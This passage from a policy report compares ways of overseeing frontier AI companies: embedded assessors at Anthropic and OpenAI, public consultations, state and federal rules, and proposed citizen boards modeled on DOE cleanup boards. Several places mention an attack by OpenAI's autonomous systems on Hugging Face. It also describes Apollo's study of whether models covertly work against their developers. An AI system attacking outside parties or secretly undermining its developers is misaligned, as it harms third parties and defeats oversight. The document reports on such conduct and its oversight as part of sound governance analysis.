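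Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trust elects a majority of the company's directors. According to an October 2026 Fortune report on Anthropic's filing to go public, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

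The trustees can choose most of the company's directors, which gives them far more power than any local board had. If they thought the company was neglecting its mission, they could in principle replace the directors who supervise its managers. But the trustees choose their own successors, so no city, union or other outside group can appoint one. Savannah River's board also chose its own members, and it ended up with few strong critics.

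### Researchers inside the companies

An embedded assessor works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded assessors in September 2026, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise followed the disclosure of details about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, another AI company.

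The companies say they need assessors because they can't publish everything that bears on safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show the evidence to outsiders, who then tell the public what they conclude. The company chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

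Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian, adds that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI's program is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations:

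- Apollo Research is studying whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside the models as they work.

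The terms for three of these arrangements show how much the word "embedded" can cover.

| Assessor | Staff or time | What it can see | What it can publish | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, and conversations with staff | Its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto | Information in narrow preset categories, such as customer data |
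| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, including an account of their limits | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | A report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

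METR has deep access at OpenAI, but only on a particular subject. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's researchers can set their own priorities within the chosen training run, test saved copies of the model from different stages, and read OpenAI's monitoring records. Similarly, at Rocky Flats, DOE restricted the subject of the citizens' review but not how the experts did their calculations.

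Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people who will see valuable secrets, though a company could also use them to exclude a researcher it found difficult.

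Assessors' access to employees has also drawn criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees matter because they "help you find your blind spots."

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, said it was giving them deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims. Both sides may be right, because an assessor can have excellent access to one training run and still know little about the rest of the company.

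### What the assessors may tell the public

METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research on November 5, after its staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

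METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It also guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup came from using AI in the research itself.

An outsider can check only part of this. Scores on Anthropic's index of many AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but METR got only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

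METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the internal evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

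METR was free to report its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing. The members of the Los Alamos board had no similar way to judge what they were missing when DOE's cleanup website went offline after 2001.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, but the terms it announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories set in advance. Syzov's examples are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR's staff had started work in August, before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower terms let the public see more of the evidence.

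Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its limits, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Under a stricter rule, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions.

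The rule may prevent an assessor from publishing office gossip as fact. But it would also make it harder for employees to raise safety concerns with an outsider, as workers at Valdez did. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who fears the company's reaction will probably stay quiet. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

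Transluce faces the most serious restriction. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and will be able to read the text the model produces as it reasons, but it can't publish results on that model. Companies often use their newest systems internally before the public hears of them, so the public won't see some of the findings it might most want to know. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has a formal oversight role at OpenAI, but the public will have to trust it to act on the findings.

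### What the assessors have changed

The best evidence of influence comes from before METR began working inside Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on the danger that Anthropic's models could automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated its review to account for changes it said it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It published both reviews with an explanation of how they differed.

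This is useful because readers can compare the reviews. But the result is modest, because METR improved the argument for a decision without showing that Anthropic would otherwise have decided differently. DOE's counts of accepted advice have the same weakness.

In its November assessment, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The estimate worried people in the field, and some called for new regulation. An assessor with no power over a company can still give lawmakers and the public evidence they would not otherwise have, as the Prince William Sound council did with its report on the Valdez terminal.

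It is too early to judge OpenAI's program, since Transluce's six weeks were due to start only in early December. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the pilot, warned that such work "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It is fair to judge Apollo's own reports by the same criteria when they appear.

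### Who controls the assessors

METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, devices and workspace. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

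A watchdog can stay independent even when the company it oversees funds it. The Prince William Sound council has done so with Alyeska's money, but Alyeska can't choose the council's members or easily stop paying. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors, whose access depends on agreements and public promises.

In September, before Anthropic announced its terms, the blogger SE Gyges made a harsher case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those people. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

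The strongest complaint about METR is that it lacks authority. It can only publish its findings, whereas bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank. METR's social ties to the companies are also a concern, but they are hard to avoid in a small field where few outsiders know how to do the work. Those ties also haven't stopped METR from publicly criticizing Anthropic's risk report.

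Goodfire's independence is less clear, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. That makes its work closer to consulting than to public oversight. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work, although he also cited a report that Goodfire had rejected OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. He welcomed the program as a whole because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise.

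### Asking about a thousand people

Companies have consulted the public mainly about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They added more than 1,100 and cast about 38,000 votes.

The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each version. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

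This was an experiment, and Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole, but it added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models in 2024. The change is small, but its origin is clearer than that of most changes DOE credits to its boards.

OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, but rejected other changes that participants favored, such as letting its models write political messages tailored to particular audiences.

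OpenAI was reasonably worried about mass political persuasion, and a survey should not automatically settle such a question. But the company wrote the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which ones to accept. The participants had no continuing body that could ask the company for its reasons or check later whether the models followed the new text.

A survey can reflect a population better than a board of 20 volunteers, which will always include too many people with free time. It also takes little of each participant's time. But it can't provide the long education that changed minds on the Fernald board, so someone who ranks a few chatbot answers has little chance to discover that the question was badly framed.

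### Experts with access, and a public without it

A good argument exists for leaving the work inside the companies to experts. Few citizens could make sense of raw training records, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Bank examiners are also unelected, but they work for public agencies under laws that elected representatives wrote, while the AI companies' assessors chose their field and then negotiated their own terms.

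Experts can also answer only some of the questions. METR can estimate how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, and may be better placed to do so than anyone else outside the company. But its researchers have no special standing to decide whether the public should accept the risks of going that fast. Transluce similarly writes of its own work that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight."

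The two public consultations did not fill that gap, because they covered what a model should say or refuse to say but not how quickly a company should build the next one. The participants also had none of the internal evidence about training, failures and the pace of research that the companies now show to their assessors.

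## How an AI company differs from a cleanup site

A cleanup site has a fence, contamination that engineers can measure, and a federal agency in charge. A frontier AI company has customers all over the world, a product that changes every few months, and private owners who can turn visitors away. These differences would make a citizen board for an AI company harder to choose, inform and protect than any of DOE's local boards. Some of these problems have reasonable solutions, but several of those solutions depend on a regulator that the United States did not have in December 2026.

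### Who counts as a neighbor

DOE could fill a local board from the counties around a site because most of the danger was there, but someone harmed by an AI model could live anywhere. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that lawyers filed a class-action suit against OpenAI after its autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Nobody could have used location to identify Hugging Face beforehand as being at risk. Any 20 Americans on a board for OpenAI would have no better claim to their seats than millions of others, and people in other countries would have no seats.

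An AI board could choose its members by lottery. Organizers would invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, education and other respects. Members chosen this way don't have to claim that they face any special risk. The board could also give seats to organizations, as Hanford did. Cleanup boards never represented everyone at risk either, since Texans had no vote on the waste that Fernald sent to their state.

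A lottery is a fair way to choose board members, but it leaves them without an organized group to support them. Fernald's neighbors could go back to court, and a fishing town on Prince William Sound can send a new representative if the old one gives up. If an AI company stopped inviting 20 randomly chosen people, hardly anyone would notice. Seats for organizations would probably last longer, though someone would have to decide which unions, consumer groups and professions should get them.

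### Data centers do have neighbors

Data centers are an exception, because they use land, water and electricity in a particular place. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on November 3, 2026. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed the industry. In the remaining contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

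Two towns have given their voters continuing power to approve or reject certain large projects, which DOE's local boards never had. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs voter approval if it covers more than 50 acres, uses more than 20 megawatts of power, or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a project on a former factory site needs voter approval if it would cost more than $450 million.

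Many of these towns voted because a local fight was already under way, so they are not a representative sample of the country. Voters' reasons were also mostly local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cites electricity costs and local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, cites anger over utility bills and pollution. The votes show that people will organize against AI infrastructure near their homes, but they give little evidence of what those people think of the models.

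A board modeled on DOE's would suit a data center well, because its members could live nearby and check promises about noise and water. But it would soon face the same limit as the Los Alamos board, whose members could discuss old waste but not weapons work. People who live beside a data center have no greater stake in how its models behave than people a thousand miles away. If neighbors blocked the building, the company could train the same model somewhere else.

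### Damage done and damage feared

Cleanup boards began with contamination already in the ground. Engineers could measure it, estimate the dose to a farmer or a park visitor, and put a price on each option. Nobody can make similar estimates for the worst risks of AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Models quickly reach the top scores on a test, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate may no longer describe the system a month after it is issued.

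The difference is greatest for the dangers that worry people most. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a plan for federal rules, covers loss of human control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Khan (2026), in a critique with the same title, points out that neither has an accepted measure. A board that tried to weigh such risks might follow whichever expert spoke last. It might also relax after a few uneventful years, as many people around Prince William Sound had before 1989.

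Cleanup was less certain than this objection suggests. The plutonium limit at Rocky Flats depended heavily on whether a family might live on the land long after DOE's controls had failed, and citizens changed the limit by changing that assumption. The Prince William Sound council spends much of its time on a spill that may never happen. Lay members can deal with an uncertain future when someone lays out the assumptions for them. But the citizens at Rocky Flats had a dose calculation that all sides more or less accepted and could rerun with different numbers, and a board at an AI company would have no equivalent.

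Mistakes may also be harder to undo at an AI company. When the plan to turn Fernald's silo waste into glass failed, workers used cement instead. An AI company can reverse some decisions too, as long as it runs the model on its own computers. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes an example from June 2026, when the government ordered a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's top models. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on July 1. But no company can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after someone has published or stolen them. A board's advice on decisions that could lead to this is useful only if the company gets it beforehand.

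### Thirty days against ninety

The local boards work slowly, even when everyone cooperates. DOE is supposed to try to answer a recommendation within 90 days, and the scientists whom citizens hired at Rocky Flats took about 18 months to do their work. Under the executive order of June 2026, AI companies may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. If a citizen board sent its advice on the first day, a company that followed DOE's timetable might not reply until two months after it had shared the model with those partners.

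A volunteer board therefore can't review every release. It could still advise on rules that apply to many releases, such as which test results should cause a delay and who in the company may overrule the safety staff. Fernald's members advised on how the land would be used, and the answer guided years of digging without their having to approve each truckload of soil. Todd Martin, who chaired the Hanford board, likewise thought it did best when it stated its values before the agencies decided.

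Paid staff can also follow events that volunteers can't, as the Prince William Sound council's employees do with tanker traffic. An AI board with a similar office could at least find out when a company changed its plans. The harder problem is that a company can rewrite its safety framework (the published rules on what it tests for and how it responds). Members who spent a year learning the old version would then have to learn the new one.

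### Open meetings and dangerous knowledge

A board under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) would normally have to meet in public, but an AI company's most important evidence may include trade secrets, unreleased capabilities or instructions that would help an attacker. The board couldn't review this material in an open meeting, and if it reviewed the material privately, its members couldn't tell the public why they reached their conclusions.

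The security problem is real. Nguyen and colleagues warn that any body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A board member who takes the papers home, such as a retired teacher, would be an easier target than a government laboratory.

But citizens mainly need to know what the company tested, roughly what it found, who objected and what the managers did about it. They rarely need the model's weights or the details of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies, from the first day, sort findings into public ratings, confidential results for the company, and classified details. A board could work mostly from the public material and have its own expert, who is allowed to see more, judge whether the summary is fair. The members would have to trust that expert, as Fernald's members trusted their consultant.

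Someone also has to decide what counts as secret. OpenAI's plan would let companies redact their safety reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan thinks these categories could cover almost anything, and notes that the plan's annual audit would check whether a company followed its own framework but not check its redactions. Khan proposes filing a complete copy with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes. This would help a citizen board a great deal, because board members at Los Alamos could never tell whether DOE was withholding more than necessary.

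### A company can close its door

FACA governs advice to federal agencies, so it gives nobody a right to enter a private company. DOE is a public agency, and it still won in court when former board members at Los Alamos challenged their removal. An AI company would have an even easier case. It could choose the members, hear their advice without acting on it, and disband the board after a year, or after nine days, as Google did with its ethics council.

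The citizens' council in Prince William Sound could act as a check on privately owned oil companies because federal law gave it a role in the spill plans that the companies need. AI companies had no comparable legal requirement in December 2026, though a law requiring them to get approval before releasing a model could create one.

A board could instead advise the government agency that oversees the companies. FACA would then require open meetings and balanced membership, but the agency would have power over appointments and agendas. Members would also learn only what the agency could demand from the companies and was willing to share. DOE's boards, by contrast, advised the organization doing the cleanup.

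### What ordinary people can learn about AI

President Trump raised the objection about expertise in September 2026, when he told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. He was talking about outsiders in general, but a volunteer who meets a few times a year would start with far less expertise than a professional auditor.

The best-documented test of lay people on an AI question comes from Britain. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems. The more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions. They chose between the systems for two medical tasks, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, and for two non-medical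 tasks involving job applicants and criminal offenders.

In medicine, the jurors favored accuracy, largely because a wrong decision could do so much harm. For the other tasks, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations could help people learn from a refusal and help staff spot bias. The researchers concluded that the public may value explanations in medicine less than professionals often assume. This suggests that lay people can weigh a real trade-off in AI and may correct experts' guesses about what the public wants.

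A smaller exercise dealt more directly with frontier AI. In November 2023 Connected by Data, a British campaign group, recruited 11 members of the public by lottery to follow public events around the government's AI Safety Summit. They listened to experts for several days and then wrote recommendations, including an international body to govern AI and a continuing role for citizens. The recommendations were sensible, but general enough that the organizers might have predicted them. Eleven people are also too few to show what a larger group would have decided.

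Both exercises tested members' judgment more than their ability to scrutinize evidence. The jury organizers told members how accurate each system was, whereas members of a company's board would have to ask whether the company's figures were right. Neither group had confidential evidence or met for long enough to see whether a company kept its promises. These results do not show that lay people could catch a misleading safety report.

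Cleanup boards had the same weakness and dealt with it by hiring help. Independent help would be harder to find in AI. Khan counts roughly five frontier companies, and Nguyen and colleagues say expertise is increasingly concentrated in private firms. The Rocky Flats citizens could hire radiation scientists from South Carolina who did not depend on the plant. In AI, the best experts available to a citizen board might have worked for the company, hope to work there, or already be assessing it under contract.

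### The government's early look

At Hanford, the board could take its advice to regulators who held DOE to enforceable deadlines under the Tri-Party Agreement. Federal oversight of AI companies is much looser. The order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The government must protect the companies' confidential information, and the order rules out a mandatory license.

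The final order allows up to 30 days for the review before the company releases the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier version would have allowed 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The companies and the government choose those partners together, mainly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The order gives citizens no role.

The government applied more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. It used export controls against Anthropic ten days later, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

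This gives the government leverage over the companies but gives a citizen board little to work with. Members of Hanford's board could read a deadline and point out that DOE had missed it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argued in June that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. In ordinary rulemaking, agencies usually publish a draft and consider comments from anyone who sends them, but the public had no such opportunity under this system.

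In late September six companies signed an accord with Trump, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's directors to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wanted about ten people to oversee it. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to aim for a committee meeting by the end of January. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

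The government's own body for this work is the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Such groups might get a hearing, but an invitation to comment would give them much less influence than a seat.

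### Three state laws

The states have done more in public. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports as the laws' common core.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish their frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours to report one. It covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster,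 reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028.

The main duties in these laws give the public access to documents, but not seats on a board. They would still help a board created some other way. Its members could compare a company's conduct with its published framework and report discrepancies to a state official who can impose fines. That is closer to Hanford's arrangement than anything in the June order, although the states mostly require companies to disclose what they do rather than ask permission.

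### Three bills in Congress

The three main federal bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. None had passed by early December.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
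| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

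The FRONTIER Act has already changed a great deal. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a July version with Republican sponsors and uniform national standards meant to avoid differing state rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored that version, has not formally signed on to the new one. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, but most of its measures would be delayed 18 months.

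Hashim and colleagues describe roles for officials and professional evaluators in these bills, but no seats for members of the public. The bills could still supply what a citizen board would otherwise lack. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would give the companies something to lose, as the spill plans do in Alaska. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit the pace of development, and where to set that limit depends partly on how much risk people will accept for faster progress.

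Supporters of ordinary government would say that elected officials should decide how society manages the risks, and OpenAI's plan takes this position. Its design is weaker than the bills because the federal evaluator could recommend changes but not block a release, and companies could release their models if the evaluator missed its deadline. In June, Anthropic proposed a tougher system, modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment.

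The democratic argument against citizen boards is serious, because voters can remove a member of Congress but not a volunteer on a board. But Congress oversaw DOE throughout the years when DOE's plants were contaminating their neighbors' water, and DOE still found that it needed local boards. Elected officials have little time for the details of any one site or company. A board can supplement their work, though it would have no good claim to overrule them.

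### A regulator modeled on Wall Street's

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made a proposal that comes closer to including the public. He called for a standards body modeled on FINRA, through which the brokerage industry pays for and runs much of its own regulation under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. On July 17, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

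FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber the industry's representatives on its board. That gives outsiders more formal weight than they have at any AI company's auditor. But a public governor is someone without close business ties to the industry, not necessarily an ordinary investor. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the outsiders' interests can change and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

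Their larger worry is money. They compare evaluators paid by the AI companies they assess to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers they rated and whose reputation collapsed in 2008. They would use only non-industry money to write the safety standards but let the companies pay for shared testing tools. They would also put funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, in the same multiyear agreements so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Alyeska's contract with the Prince William Sound council similarly covers both funding and access.

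Nguyen and colleagues also want reserved seats for public interest organizations and allied governments, with protected funding to study effects on matters such as privacy. They argue that people won't trust a certificate from a body that excludes those it affects. These seats would go to organizations, as most of Hanford's did, so an ordinary citizen would get one only if an organization sent them.

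## A citizen board for an AI company, tried on three decisions

Several writers in 2026 proposed giving the public a lasting say over AI, in response to a gap in AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes it, there is no forum where a company has to justify its safety decisions, and nobody can penalize it for a poor answer. State laws now make companies publish some of their reasoning, but the public still has nowhere to question it.

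### Proposals for citizen bodies

The most detailed proposal uses government contracts as leverage. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) suggested a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve two-year terms after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for training AI models from candidates submitted by companies, research groups and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

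The contracts would give companies a reason to cooperate, much as Alyeska's need for approved spill plans does in Alaska. But a company could submit its own constitution and, if the council chose it, change nothing. Experts from government and industry would also write the training materials, so members would learn the subject largely from the people they were supposed to check, as many members of DOE's boards did. Frazier admits that the plan may have fatal flaws. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) welcomes it as a move from public input toward public oversight. Rose, who worked on Meta's public consultations, would have citizens set the priorities and leave the technical work to experts.

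Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, want bodies that rule on particular decisions. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* lists the minimum conditions for such a body. The company must not be able to take back the funding. Members need fixed, staggered terms and protection from removal without cause, and they should come from around the world. The body must publish its reasons, and the company must respond publicly to both the body's binding decisions and its advice.

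Yoshino and Lemos point to their own board's record of more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations at least in part. Like DOE's count, this one is flawed because it gives easy and hard advice equal weight. Frazier objects that the Oversight Board consists of elite lawyers and former officials with no direct connection to Meta's users, and that it often seems to pick cases in the headlines. The criticism of its membership is fair, but a board of ordinary citizens could adopt the same protections.

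The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). In Fortune (2023), they had already called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating but each will leave to chase a hare if they doubt the others. Each company might slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same. Evaluators who are engaged by a company and apply its own definition of danger can't provide that assurance.

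Landemore also worries that assemblies may be too slow. In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggested starting with a worldwide consultation through chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Live online discussions and then in-person assemblies would revise it. Landemore concedes that the models summarizing people's views have unusual values of their own. The companies would also be running a consultation about how to limit themselves, so Landemore proposes that the United Nations take over the final stage.

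*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by the group One Project, proposes that citizens set global limits and a technical body turn them into standards. It cites a poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules. To those who worry that assemblies are too slow, it answers that they can write policy in weeks. It also counts France's climate convention as a success. In *Democracy without division*, a skeptical review of Landemore's book on citizen rule, the British journalist John Rentoul (2026) calls the French assemblies a failed attempt by President Macron to get around opposition to fuel taxes, but he credits Ireland's assemblies with helping politicians act on same-sex marriage and abortion. Both countries' experience suggests that an assembly's influence depends heavily on what politicians do with its advice.

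The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports the closest proposal to a standing board, a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI in the United Kingdom. The recommendation came from a one-day event with 99 participants, many of them from government, health care, finance and universities. Such an assembly would advise the government, so it would learn about a company's unreleased models only if the government knew about them and chose to share that information.

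The blogger Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that citizens are well placed to decide how much risk is acceptable and to judge afterward whether an institution behaved properly, but not to diagnose a technical failure, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. In an emergency, Xiyue argues, officials should act quickly within limits that citizens helped set beforehand. Xiyue was writing about temporary assemblies, and a standing board with its own experts could do somewhat more.

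### An illustrative board

None of these proposals describes a lasting board that oversees one company and has its own staff and a right to see evidence. The board in the table illustrates how one could work for a single frontier AI company, with features borrowed from the cleanup boards and the Alaskan council.

| Feature | Choice | Reason from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A federal law that lets the company release its most capable models only while it funds the board, plus a contract that guarantees access | Alyeska would face stricter rules if it stopped paying its council |
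| Members | 24 people: 12 from organizations and 12 chosen by lottery | Organizations can replace a member who gives up, but they leave out people who belong to none |
| Appointments | Organizations name their own members, and an independent office runs the lottery | DOE replaced its critics at Los Alamos and left seats empty at Hanford |
| Terms | Three years, staggered and renewable once; members stay until a successor arrives | Fernald's long-serving members intimidated newcomers, and slow approvals emptied seats at Hanford |
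| Staff | Six general staff and six technical experts, all hired by the board | Rocky Flats citizens needed their own scientists to challenge the plutonium limit |
| Notice | 30 days before a major release, and 72 hours after the company confirms a serious incident | Fernald's board had most influence before the binding decisions |
| Secret material | Five members and two staff experts with security clearances | Los Alamos members could not judge whether DOE withheld too much |
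| Written answers | Within 30 days, or five days for urgent advice, with copies to regulators | Written replies let DOE's boards check its promises, and Hanford's regulators could take up the board's advice |
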